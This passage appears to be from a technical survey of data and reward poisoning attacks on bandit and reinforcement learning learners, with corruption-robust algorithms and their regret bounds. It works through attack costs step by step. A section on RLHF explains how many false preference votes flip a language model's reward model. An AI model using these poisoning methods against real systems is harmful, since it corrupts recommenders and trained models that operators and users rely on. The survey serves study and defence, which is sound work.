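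*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that editing every reward is unrealistic in settings such as a restaurant app. Its attacker cannot change genuine ratings but can add fake ones for any arm, within the permitted range. Against UCB, a fake low rating lowers the arm's average and raises its count, which shrinks its exploration bonus.

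Because rewards must stay within a permitted range, unpopular targets require more fake records. Suppose an arm has 100 genuine records with an average of 0.8, and the lowest possible reward is 0. Lowering its average to 0.2 takes 300 fake zeros, but lowering it to 0.02 takes 3,900.

One test of the attack used ratings of ten films from MovieLens, a public dataset, with the least popular film as the target. With one million records in total, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time. The attack did equally well when the attacker could add at most ten fake ratings per film at a time and had to wait between batches. When the attacker added the same fake ratings at random times, UCB chose the target 0.02% of the time. Timing probably matters so much because genuine ratings of popular films soon outnumber the fakes.

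The learner in these tests had no filter and received genuine ratings only for films it had recommended. On many real services, users also rate items they find for themselves. Zeng and colleagues note that if such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake ratings at a steady rate too.

### When promoting the target is cheaper

Many bandit systems start with a log of past interactions. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies one-shot poisoning, in which an attacker adds fake records to this log but can do nothing after deployment, so the learner then trains on a clean stream.

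Suppose the target's true mean is at the minimum, 0, and the highest reward is 1. The attacker wants UCB to choose the target in all T rounds. To keep the target's average at a height h despite T genuine zeros, it needs about Th fake top ratings. It also has to add enough fake zeros to each of the other K−1 arms to shrink their bonuses to h. The total is roughly

Th + 9σ²(K−1) log T / h²

At the minimum, the first term is twice the second, so two thirds of the fake records promote the target. Zeng, Poon and colleagues prove that, for targets this close to the minimum, any attack with nearly the lowest possible cost must split its records this way. They link the result to research on Amazon sellers who paid for five-star reviews of their own products.

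The number of fake records grows in proportion to T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3), so its share of T shrinks toward zero as T grows, but it can still be large. With ten arms, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, or 12% of T. If the target's mean is well above the minimum, the number falls to order K log T.

### Arms that share parameters

In the problems so far, a reward from one arm gives the learner no information about the others, so the attacker can lower each arm's rewards separately. In a linear bandit, each arm has a feature vector x and a mean reward x·θ. All the arms share the unknown θ, so changing one arm's rewards also changes the learner's estimates for the others.

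*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) shows that this sometimes protects the learner. Suppose θ is (1, 1) and the attacker promotes the first of three arms.

| Arm | Features | True mean | Mean if the learner believes θ = (a, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + a |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − a |

If the attack succeeds, the learner pulls the target almost every round and learns from genuine rewards that the second entry of θ is 1. The attacker can still mislead it about the first entry, a. But the estimates for the other two arms add up to 4 whatever the learner believes about a, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and the target cannot look best. Without the third arm, the attacker could make the learner believe that θ is (−2, 1), and the second arm would appear to pay 0.

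The general condition is that a false θ must exist, no longer than the permitted maximum, that gives the target its true mean and every other arm a strictly lower one. A convex quadratic program can check this. If such a θ exists, an attacker who knows the true θ can steer any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T, with a total change to the rewards that also grows more slowly than T. If it doesn't exist, no attack within that limit can reliably steer LinUCB, a standard version of UCB for linear bandits. An attacker could still raise the target's own rewards if the total change were allowed to grow in proportion to T.

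Wang, Xu and Wang conclude that ordinary bandits, whose arms share no features, are always attackable. In their proof, they lower the other arms' rewards as far as necessary and overlook the limit on the length of θ. When the target's reward is close to the lowest permitted, that limit can rule out the false θ, because there may be too little room to place the other arms below the target.

An attacker who doesn't know θ must first learn the target arm's true mean reward. The attacker makes the target look best for a while to observe its genuine rewards, checks the condition and then attacks. The total corruption this attack needs has a proven upper bound of order T^(3/4) against LinUCB, ignoring logarithmic factors, and T^(4/5) against a variant designed to tolerate corruption. Both bounds grow much faster than log T. Other algorithms limit the damage to an amount that grows with the corruption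 budget. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that do this even when the attacker sees the chosen arm before corrupting its reward.

In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees information about each user before choosing an arm. If every arm has its own θ, the attacker can again lower each arm's rewards separately. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that such an attacker can steer any algorithm while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) edit stored rewards so that the learner chooses a particular arm for a particular kind of user.

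An attacker may falsify the information about users instead of the rewards. *Learning to Attack* tested such attacks on real datasets and found that the regret of two UCB-style neural learners rose quickly over 5,000 rounds, while a neural version of Thompson sampling consistently had lower regret. Thompson sampling may be harder to manipulate because it chooses randomly.

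## Poisoning reinforcement learning agents

A bandit algorithm's choices determine which rewards it sees, and a reinforcement learner's choices also determine which state it faces next. The learner, called an agent, observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It seeks the policy with the highest total reward, usually discounted by a factor γ per step. The agent is therefore solving its own Markov decision process, which is contained within the attacker's control problem. The attacker's state includes both the agent's current state and everything the agent has learned.

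### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After every step, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1−η) Q(s, a) + η (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The update rule is the same as the averaging learner's, except that the data point includes the agent's estimate of future reward.

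Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use an example with two states, A and B. Staying put earns 1 and moving to the other state earns 0. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, and moving once before staying is worth 9. Suppose the table holds these correct values, η is 0.5, and the agent stays at A. With the true reward, the entry remains at 10. If an attacker changes the reward from 1 to −2, the entry becomes

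0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.9 × 10) = 8.5

This is below 9, so the agent now prefers to leave A. Three more stays at A with true rewards would raise the entry to 8.8, 8.95 and then 9.03, and restore the right preference. But the agent stays at A only when it explores, so the correction may take a long time.

### Forcing a policy through recorded rewards

Ma and colleagues attack an agent that learns from a fixed record of past steps. The agent averages the recorded rewards for each state and action, estimates the transition probabilities, and computes the best policy. The attacker may change only the rewards and wants the agent to learn a target policy π†. This one-shot poisoning looks at first like a bilevel problem.

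The attacker can remove the inner problem. The Bellman equation contains a maximum over actions, but if the attack succeeds, the target action is the maximum, so the attacker can write it in directly. The problem becomes to minimise the size of the reward changes subject to

- R(s, a) = the average altered reward for that state and action
- Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, π†(s′))]
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m for every other action a

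where m is a safety margin. All the constraints are linear, so the program is convex and standard software finds the true optimum. A solution always exists. The attacker can set Q to m for every target action and 0 for every other, then work backwards to the rewards that produce this table, which are (1−γ)m and −γm.

In the two-state example, suppose the target policy is to move every time, with m = 1. If the record contains each state-action pair once, the attack with the smallest sum of squared changes swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. With more data, the attacker has more rewards to alter, and if every pair appears equally often, the smallest sum of absolute changes grows in proportion to the size of the record, as it does for a plain average.

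The changes can still be small relative to the rewards. In a test with a simulated vehicle and 400 recorded steps, the attack made the learned controller drive the vehicle to a point one unit from its proper destination. The square root of the summed squared changes was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards. The figures were 2.64 and 21.61 in one grid maze, and 0.38 and 11.09 in another.

### Changing rewards or transitions during training

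Swapping the rewards for staying and moving would be a poor attack on an agent that learns live because the attacker would have to falsify a reward at almost every step, as when raising the target arm's rewards in a bandit. A better attack leaves the reward for moving at 0 and cuts the reward for staying from 1 to −1. Each falsified reward then changes by 2 instead of 1, but the attacker falsifies few of them because the agent rarely stays.

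Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) generalise this idea in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. Their agent maximises its undiscounted average reward per step. The attacker knows the environment but not the agent's algorithm. It designs a false environment in which the target policy is best by a margin m, and gives the agent feedback from that environment. As with bandits, an agent whose regret grows more slowly than time deviates from the target policy less and less often. If the attacker leaves the target policy's feedback unchanged, the average amount by which it alters feedback per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

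To find the smallest cuts, the attacker only has to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in one state. With 100 states and two actions, that means 100 comparisons instead of about 10³⁰. The reward for a wrong action a in state s must fall by

(ρ′ − ρ + m) / μ′

or by nothing if this is negative. Here ρ is the target policy's average reward, ρ′ is the average reward of the policy that takes a in s and otherwise follows the target, and μ′ is the share of time that this second policy spends in s. The division by μ′ is necessary because the cut takes effect only while the agent is in that state.

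An attacker who cannot change the rewards may still be able to change which states the agent's actions lead to, for example by manipulating demand in a market where the agent manages stock. One such attack makes actions that deviate from the target policy lead more often to the state with the lowest value under that policy. Attacks on transitions cannot work if every state and action gives the same reward, because no change to the transitions can then make one policy better than another.

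Rakhsha and colleagues tested both attacks on an environment with four states and two actions. Reward attacks were feasible for every margin tested, from 0 to 1, but transition attacks were infeasible above 0.85. In live training with a margin of 0.1, both attacks led the agent to the target policy, and the average attack cost fell over time. For versions that also altered the target policy's feedback, the total attack cost grew in proportion to time.

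These attackers know the true environment. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an attacker that knows neither the environment nor the agents' learning algorithms. The attacker targets a series of agents and provably performs nearly as well as the best white-box attack.

### How large the changes must be

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies when an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ can force a Q-learning agent to learn a target policy. The attacker tries to minimize the number of steps at which the agent's Q-table does not match the target policy.

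A change of Δ at every step adds up to Δ/(1−γ) after discounting. The attacker can lower the best action's value and raise the target action's value by at most that amount each, so it can close a gap of at most 2Δ/(1−γ). This gives the two lower thresholds in the table. The gaps are differences between the true values of actions. The example, described below, is a row of five cells with γ = 0.9.

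| Limit on each change | Threshold | Value in the example | Proven result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | (1−γ)/2 × smallest gap between the best and second-best action | 0.0069 | Agent ends up with the true best policy |
| Below Δ₂ | (1−γ)/2 × largest gap between the best and target action | 0.0069 | Agent never settles on the target policy |
| Above Δ₃ | (1+γ)/2 × largest gap between the best and target action | 0.132 | A fixed attack succeeds in all but finitely many steps on average |

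A fixed attack changes the reward by an amount that depends only on the state and action. To prove the last result, Zhang and colleagues raise the value of each target action by Δ/(1+γ) and lower the values of the other actions by the same amount. The reward changes that produce these values never exceed Δ.

With γ = 0.9, Δ₃ is 19 times Δ₂, and the theorems don't settle what happens between them. In the two-state example, Δ₂ is 0.05 and Δ₃ is 0.95, while a fixed attack needs changes just above 0.5. Fixed attacks also worked in the row of cells at Δ = 0.1, below Δ₃.

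### What watching the agent adds

The row of cells has a goal at its right end, and the agent starts next to it. The agent loses 0.1 for each move and gains 1 for reaching the goal. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost cell, and to go right everywhere else.

A fixed attack is slow here because the target policy leads the agent away from the wall. The agent explores in 10% of steps, so it goes left in only 5% of steps. At that rate, it first reaches the leftmost cell after about 8,000 steps on average, and each extra cell multiplies the wait by about 19. In the experiment, a fixed attack with Δ = 0.2 needed 9,430 steps.

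An adaptive attacker, who can read the agent's table, first lures the agent to the wall:

1. It ranks the states where it wants a particular action, starting with the one farthest from the agent's starting point.
2. It rewards moves towards the first of these states and punishes others, each time by just enough to change the agent's preference.
3. When the agent arrives, the attacker teaches it the target action in the same way.
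4. It moves on to the next state on the list, without disturbing what it has already taught.

With Δ = 1, this took 30 steps, and a version improved by reinforcement learning took 13. The higher limit explains little of the difference, since fixed attacks improved only slightly as Δ rose. But a change of 1 is ten times the penalty for a move, and at Δ = 0.1 the adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

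The paper's abstract states that fixed attacks "require exponential steps" in the number of states, but its theorem gives only an upper limit, which can be exponential, on the steps one fixed attack needs. The evidence that fixed attacks are this slow comes from the row of cells. As the row grew from 3 to 12 cells, the number of steps needed grew exponentially for the best fixed attack found and only linearly for the adaptive attacks. The proven limit for adaptive attacks is polynomial for grid-like environments, provided that Δ is large, episodes are not too long and the number of targeted states grows no faster than the logarithm of the total. The last condition is needed because the limit is exponential in the number of targeted states.

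The comparison also doesn't separate the adaptive attack's two advantages, which are that it changes over time and that it responds to the agent. An attack that rewarded going left for the first few dozen steps and then switched to the fixed attack would probably gain much of the same speed without reading the table. Timing matters more here than for the averaging learner because the attacker has to bring the agent to the states where it can be taught.

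### When shared features protect the agent

In a tabular problem, the attacker can change the value of each state-action pair separately. In a linear Markov decision process, each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a), its mean reward is φ(s, a)·θ, and the transition probabilities are linear in the features, so changing the reward for one action affects the estimates for others. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) extend the condition for linear bandits to this case in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*. They call an environment attackable if an attacker can make any learner with slowly growing regret follow the target policy in almost all of T episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T.

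Their test looks for false reward parameters θ†, one set for each step of an episode, that maximise a margin m subject to three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's value under θ† exceeds every other action's by at least m.
- The target policy's own rewards stay the same, so φ·θ† = φ·θ for its actions in those states.
- θ† is no longer than √d, where d is the number of features.

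This is a convex program, and the environment is attackable if and only if the largest margin is positive. The three-armed linear bandit from the previous section is a case with one step per episode. Its target arm has a reward of 1, and at least one of the other two arms must appear to have a reward of 2 or more, so the largest margin is −1 and the attack is impossible.

A positive margin is sufficient because the attacker can set the rewards according to θ† whenever the agent deviates. The agent then learns in a consistent environment where the target policy is best, and each deviation adds at least m to its regret. The number of deviations is therefore at most the regret divided by m, which grows more slowly than T. Each deviation adds a bounded amount to the attack cost, so the total cost also grows more slowly than T.

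To show that the condition is necessary, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one learner that resists. They use LSVI-UCB, which fits the values by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty, and argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose a cheap attack succeeds. The agent then follows the target policy in almost every episode and collects a number of rewards along its path that is proportional to T.
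2. The attacker's total changes grow more slowly than T, so their average effect on these rewards vanishes. The agent's estimates along the path approach the true values.
3. The uncertainty bonuses along the path also vanish. Since the agent still chooses the target actions, their estimated values must be at least as high as those of the alternatives, up to a vanishing error.
4. The agent's estimates therefore supply false parameters that meet all three conditions with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts a negative maximum.

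The paper gives only a brief separate argument for the case where the margin is exactly zero. The proof also requires a much heavier penalty on large weights than the original LSVI-UCB uses, although the modified learner's regret still grows slowly. The penalty increases with the number of states, so this half of the proof does not carry over directly to continuous environments, even though the paper says the characterisation does.

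Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues nevertheless experimented on continuous tasks, training networks to find approximately linear features for three simulated control problems. Because this training is random, different runs on the same task produced some features that the test classed as vulnerable and others that it classed as robust. They collected 100 of each per task and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

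| Task | Attacker's goal | Classed as vulnerable: attack succeeded | Classed as robust: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | Climb the wrong hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pole sideways | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted the outcome well, but its result applies only to a particular set of learned features. The same task can be rated "robust" with one set of features and not with another, so a "robust" result does not guarantee that the task itself is robust, or that an agent that learns different features would be.

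### Deep agents and learned world models

Most current agents use neural networks instead of tables or fixed features. Zhang and colleagues attacked one such agent, a deep Q-network that had already learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. They let only the network's last layer continue learning, to keep the attacker's problem small. A trained attacker ruined the agent's performance much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward did.

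Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker with much less knowledge, who knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. The attacker altered rewards in a small fraction of training steps and caused several standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms to learn poor policies in classical control tasks and simulated robots.

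Some agents first learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then plan with it. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers a developer who trains such a model on general data and periodically updates it with records from a deployed robot. The attacker can falsify the recorded next state in a limited fraction of these records, but does not change the states, actions or rewards. Because the attacker cannot choose the agent's policy directly, it has to make the world model predict good outcomes for bad plans.

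The attack, SWAAP, has two stages. The first searches for a harmful world model that stays close to the true dynamics but makes the agent's planner choose bad actions. The second picks the records that differ most from the harmful model's predictions. It then alters the next states in those records until the gradient of ordinary training points towards that model, while keeping the prediction errors close to their normal size.

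Hu and colleagues tested two planning agents, TD-MPC2 and DINO-WM, on three collections of simulated control tasks that include robot arms and models of human muscles. They report large drops in performance after poisoning a small fraction of the update data. The attack succeeded against filters for unusual records, a cumulative-sum test on whole trajectories, and TRIM, a training method that discards the examples the model fits worst. None of these defences was adapted to the attack. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's weights and worked with the network's internal encoding of each state. An attacker who can change only camera images would have to find images that produce the desired encoding, and Hu and colleagues offer initial evidence that this is possible.

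### Human preferences as rewards

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores. The attacker can poison the comparisons instead of the rewards.

In the usual reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer. If honest people prefer the good answer 90% of the time, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the comparisons and always votes for the bad answer reduces it to 1.45. To reverse the preference, the attacker must supply about 44% of the comparisons of that kind. Most outsiders could not supply that many for a common type of question, but for a rare topic a handful of votes may be enough.

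Most studies that measure preference poisoning, including *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, consider an attacker who corrupts a fixed set of comparisons before training. They show how sensitive the reward model or the final language model is to false votes, but not what an attacker gains by acting repeatedly. There is much less evidence on preferences that arrive over time. Bose and colleagues used only a simple reward model in their streaming tests, and the main result of *Tuning without Peeking* is a guarantee for one tuning method.

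In a live system such as a recommender, a poisoned model would also change the feedback from honest users. Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. The incident shows that users can corrupt a system through its feedback, but not how many users it takes.

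## Algorithms that tolerate a limited amount of corruption

An attacker who changes the rewards by a total of order log T over T rounds can make a standard bandit algorithm pull the wrong arm in almost every round. Other algorithms can withstand the same attack with only a small loss. Their loss depends on the size of the changes and on whether the attacker sees the learner's choice before making them.

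### The corruption budget

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the usual model, in which all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm generates a clean reward r.
3. The attacker, who knows the probabilities, the clean rewards and the history, replaces each r with an altered reward r̃.
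4. The learner draws an arm and sees only that arm's altered reward.

The corruption budget C limits the largest change in each round, summed over all rounds:

Σ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C

This attacker acts before the learner pulls an arm, whereas the attackers in the earlier section on bandits see which arm the learner pulled and then alter its reward. For them, C counts only the changes to the rewards of pulled arms.

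When the learner chooses arms at random, the amount of corruption an attack needs depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the learner draws an arm. Suppose the learner draws arm A in 1% of a million rounds, and the attacker wants to hide A's reward of 1. An attacker who moves second changes the reward by 1 only when the learner draws A, for a total corruption of about 10,000. An attacker who moves first has to change A's reward by 1 in every round, for a total of a million. If the learner is deterministic, as UCB is, the first mover can predict the arm, so both attackers need the same amount.

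An attacker who moves second, after the learner has chosen an arm, can exploit the learner's randomisation. Many randomised learners divide each reward by the probability of the arm that produced it, so that their estimates are right on average. If that probability is 1%, a second mover who changes one reward by 1 shifts the arm's estimated total by 100. A first mover's change reaches the learner only when the learner picks that arm, which happens 1% of the time, so the average shift is 1. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, identify this amplification as the main obstacle to defending such learners.

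Fake users count as first movers. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a bot that helps a competitor by repeatedly triggering an advert and never clicking on it. The bot responds after seeing the advert, but its rule for responding fixes the reward for every advert before the learner draws one. C is then at most the number of fake visits. An intruder who edits rewards after the learner has acted is a second mover.

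### How a small budget ruins an ordinary learner

Active arm elimination is a standard bandit algorithm that pulls all the arms in turn and permanently drops any that look clearly worse than the best. In a version that Wang and colleagues analyse in their work on bandits under attack, the learner drops an arm after n pulls of each if its average is below the best by more than

2√(log(2T²)/n)

Suppose users click on arm A 75% of the time and on arm B 25% of the time, and T is 1,000,000. The attacker reports every pull of A as no click and every pull of B as a click. The reported averages then differ by 1, which exceeds the threshold after 114 pulls of each arm. The learner drops A and pulls B for the rest of the run, losing about 499,900 clicks. The attacker alters at most 228 rewards, or at most 338 if the run lasts a billion rounds.

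The learner can defend itself by widening the threshold to

2(√(log(2T²)/n) + C/n)

With C = 228, the threshold after 114 pulls is about 5, larger than any possible difference between averages. As n grows, the extra term shrinks and the learner can drop B safely. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order Σ log T/Δ + KC, where Δ is an arm's gap to the best arm and the sum is over the inferior arms. The bound holds even if the attacker moves second, but the learner needs a valid upper limit on C.

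### Learning without knowing C

Lykouris and colleagues remove the need to know C by running about log T copies of the elimination algorithm. In each round, the learner picks copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and lets it choose the arm. An attacker who alters the reward before this pick doesn't know which copy will receive it. Copy 7 runs in one round out of 128 on average, so if C is 100, the expected total corruption it receives is less than 1. When a copy drops an arm, all the copies that run more often drop it too.

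If the slow copy runs in a fraction 1/C of the rounds, it needs about C times as many rounds to identify a bad arm, and the fast copies may pull that arm until the slow copy corrects them. The regret bound is therefore C times the usual regret, or order KC Σ 1/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) adds the two terms instead, giving a bound of order KC + Σ 1/Δ. The learner works in epochs of increasing length and never permanently drops an arm. In each epoch, it pulls an arm with estimated gap Δ̂ about 1/Δ̂² times, up to a logarithmic factor, and then estimates the gaps again from that epoch's rewards alone. Corruption in one epoch can distort the pulls in the next, but the learner then re-estimates the gaps from new rewards.

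The factor K remains because the attacker can lengthen an epoch. Suppose one of the K arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. If the attacker uses corruption C to hide the good arm for a whole epoch, all the arms look equal and the learner pulls each about C times in the next epoch. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the length of every epoch in advance and gives the spare pulls to the arm that looked best. This reduces the corruption term from KC to C.

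*Tsallis-INF*, by Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, uses no epochs or eliminations. It keeps an estimate L̂ᵢ of each arm's total loss, where loss is 1 minus reward, and draws arm i with probability

4 / (ηₜ(L̂ᵢ − x))²

with ηₜ = 2/√t and x chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For an arm with gap Δ, the estimated total exceeds the best arm's by about Δt, which makes the probability about 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to log T/Δ² pulls and a regret of log T/Δ. If an attacker makes the best arm look worse by 100 in total, the learner still draws that arm sometimes. With a gap of 0.5, its estimates make up the difference in about 200 rounds on average.

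Zimmert and Seldin prove an expected regret of order

Σ log T/Δ + √(C Σ log T/Δ)

assuming that the clean rewards have a single best arm. The regret also never exceeds 4√(KT) + 1, however the first mover sets the rewards. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, replace log T in the second term with a quantity close to log(T/C), which helps most when C is almost as large as T.

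These bounds apply to regret measured on the altered losses, which include any fake clicks the learner collected. An operator usually cares about genuine clicks. Regret on those can be up to 2C higher, so the algorithm's loss under attack is also of order C when measured in clean rewards.

### One attack on three learners

The two-arm example shows how these defences affect regret. The figures for the elimination algorithms leave out random variation, and those for *Tsallis-INF* are upper limits on expected regret, calculated from Zimmert and Seldin's explicit constants.

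| Learner, T = 1,000,000 | Regret with no attack | Regret when C = 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elimination | about 227 | about 499,900 |
| Elimination with a threshold widened for C = 228 | about 910 | at most about 1,210 |
| *Tsallis-INF*, attacker moves first | at most 201 | at most 1,020 |

The widened threshold makes the learner lose about 680 more clicks when there is no attack, because it must pull B 1,820 times instead of 454 before dropping it. An attack with the same budget that ruined the ordinary learner adds only about 300 lost clicks. *Tsallis-INF* needs no estimate of C and avoids the extra loss when there is no attack, but its guarantee does not hold against an attacker who acts after the learner chooses.

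### Down-weighting uncertain observations

In a linear bandit, an altered reward does the most damage when the arm's features point in a direction the learner has rarely observed. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, measure this uncertainty by

u = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

where x is the chosen arm's feature vector and Σ summarises the weighted features seen so far. They fit the rewards by least squares and give each observation the weight min(1, α/u). With α = 0.1 and a standard starting value for Σ, the first observation in a new direction has a weight of 0.1. If later observations point the same way, the weight reaches 1 after about 180 of them.

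Altering a reward then increases the estimation error by at most α times the size of the alteration, so the whole attack increases it by at most αC. If α is about √d/C, where d is the number of features, this increase is no larger than the error from ordinary noise. The regret is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, even when the attacker moves second and the available arms change every round. Earlier practical algorithms had a corruption term of dC√T. With d = 10, C = 100 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the earlier term is 1,000,000 and the new one is 1,000.

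To set α, the learner must know or guess the corruption budget C. Guessing √T keeps the regret at order d√T for any budget up to √T, but gives no useful guarantee for larger budgets.

More recent work extends the same bound. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) covers noise that often produces extreme rewards. Di and Gu also allow the underlying rewards to change arbitrarily, and still get a bound of d√T + dC when C is known. For a finite list of K arms, their bound is √(dT log K) + dC.

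The table compares the main guarantees in terms of clean rewards, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Attacker moves | Learner knows C | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at different rates | First | No | (1 + KC) Σ 1/Δ |
| Epochs of varying length | First | No | KC + Σ 1/Δ |
| Epochs of fixed length | First | No | C + Σ 1/Δ + K/(smallest Δ) |
| *Tsallis-INF* | First | No | C + Σ 1/Δ |
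| Widened threshold | Second | Yes | KC + Σ 1/Δ |
| Weighted least squares | Second | Yes | dC + d√T |
| Weighted least squares | Second | No | d√T if C is at most √T |

### What no algorithm can avoid

Gupta and colleagues show that a loss of order C is unavoidable. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the attacker swaps their rewards with probability ½ in each of the first 2C rounds. The total corruption is then C on average. During those rounds the arms look identical, so even a learner that knows C can do no better than guess, and guessing loses C on average.

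If the attacker sees which arm the learner pulls before corrupting the reward, a loss of order KC is unavoidable, where K is the number of arms and C is the number of rewards the attacker can corrupt. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the attacker changes the reward to 0 the first C times the learner pulls the good arm. A learner that doesn't know which arm is good has to pull each one more than C times to be sure of finding it.

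A second lower bound extends the log T attack to other learners. Wang and colleagues, adapting earlier results, state that if a learner's regret is R without an attack, an attacker who moves second with a budget of order R can make it lose a fixed amount per round. This is consistent with the widened threshold, because a learner designed to tolerate a budget of C already has regret of order C when nobody attacks.

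A learner that doesn't know C has to decide how much performance to give up when there is no attack. To withstand a second mover with a budget of √T, or 1,000 in a million rounds, it must accept regret of about that order even without an attack. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for unknown C runs in phases, each twice as long as the last, and eventually assumes a smaller budget in each new phase. Its regret is of order √(KT) + KC². With two arms and ignoring constants, KC² reaches 500,000 at C = 500, the most a learner could lose in the two-arm example.

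Protecting against attackers who move first adds much less regret on clean data. Hu and Chen's bound has an extra logarithmic factor in its main clean-data term. One version of *Tsallis-INF* has a leading term within a factor of 2 of the best possible when the gaps are small and the run is long. But these bounds cover only expected performance, and single runs can be worse. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, for some corruption budgets C, any learner with the best logarithmic regret on clean data has regret of order C with constant probability, even when the fake rewards are counted.

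### Online gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Limited corruption is easier to tolerate in online convex optimisation, because the learner can compute the loss of every possible model on each example. Ordinary online gradient descent, with suitable step sizes and bounded weights, has regret of order √T on the T examples it receives. Let C be the largest change that corruption makes to any permitted model's loss on each example, summed over the stream. Corruption changes the learner's total loss and the best fixed model's total loss by at most C each, so the regret on clean data is at most 2C higher than the regret on the data received.

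For the spam filter, flipping a label changes the logistic loss by exactly |w·x|. If the filter keeps every score between −5 and 5, and the attacker flips 1% of a million labels, C is at most 50,000. The extra regret is then at most 100,000, or 0.1 per message, compared with a loss of 0.69 per message for an undecided filter. If the attacker flips every label, the limit rises to 10 per message, which is too large to be informative. Van Erven and colleagues' filter is useful when single examples can have unlimited influence, because a few alterations could then make C enormous.

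In reinforcement learning, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret of order

U + √(UC) + H^(3/2) S^(7/2) A^(3/2) log² T, where U = H² S⁴ A log² T / Δ

Here H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of episodes and Δ the smallest gap. The dependence on C has the same form as for *Tsallis-INF*, but the other factors are so large that the bound is useful only for very long runs. With ten states, five steps, two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million episodes, U is about 950 million before constants, whereas the agent can lose at most 5 million if each step's reward is at most 1.

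An attacker may corrupt the transitions as well as the rewards. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) cites a 2024 result for agents whose transitions are corrupted, with regret of order √T + C, where C is additive as in the bandit bounds.

### Harm that the bounds allow

If an attacker corrupts a fixed share of the stream, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the loss the bounds allow. That loss may be acceptable. When the attacker can corrupt each round with a fixed probability of 1%, Gupta and colleagues' analysis implies an extra loss of about 1% of T, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Bounds for more general learners can be much weaker. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers contextual bandits with many kinds of reward model and assumes the attacker picks the corrupted rounds in advance. Its regret bound is of order √(TDC) when C is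 large, where D measures the complexity of the problem. Corrupting 1% of the rounds then allows a loss of about √D × 10% of T.

An attack can also succeed while the learner's regret stays low. Suppose a video site has two videos, and users watch 50% of A and 49% of B on average. An attacker who moves first and wants to promote B subtracts 0.01 from A's reward and adds 0.01 to B's in each of a million rounds, so C is 10,000. The learner then recommends B in most rounds. It loses at most 10,000, about 2% of what it could have earned, which is within every bound of order C. Robust algorithms protect the operator's total reward, so they give little protection to a good option whose competitor is almost as good.

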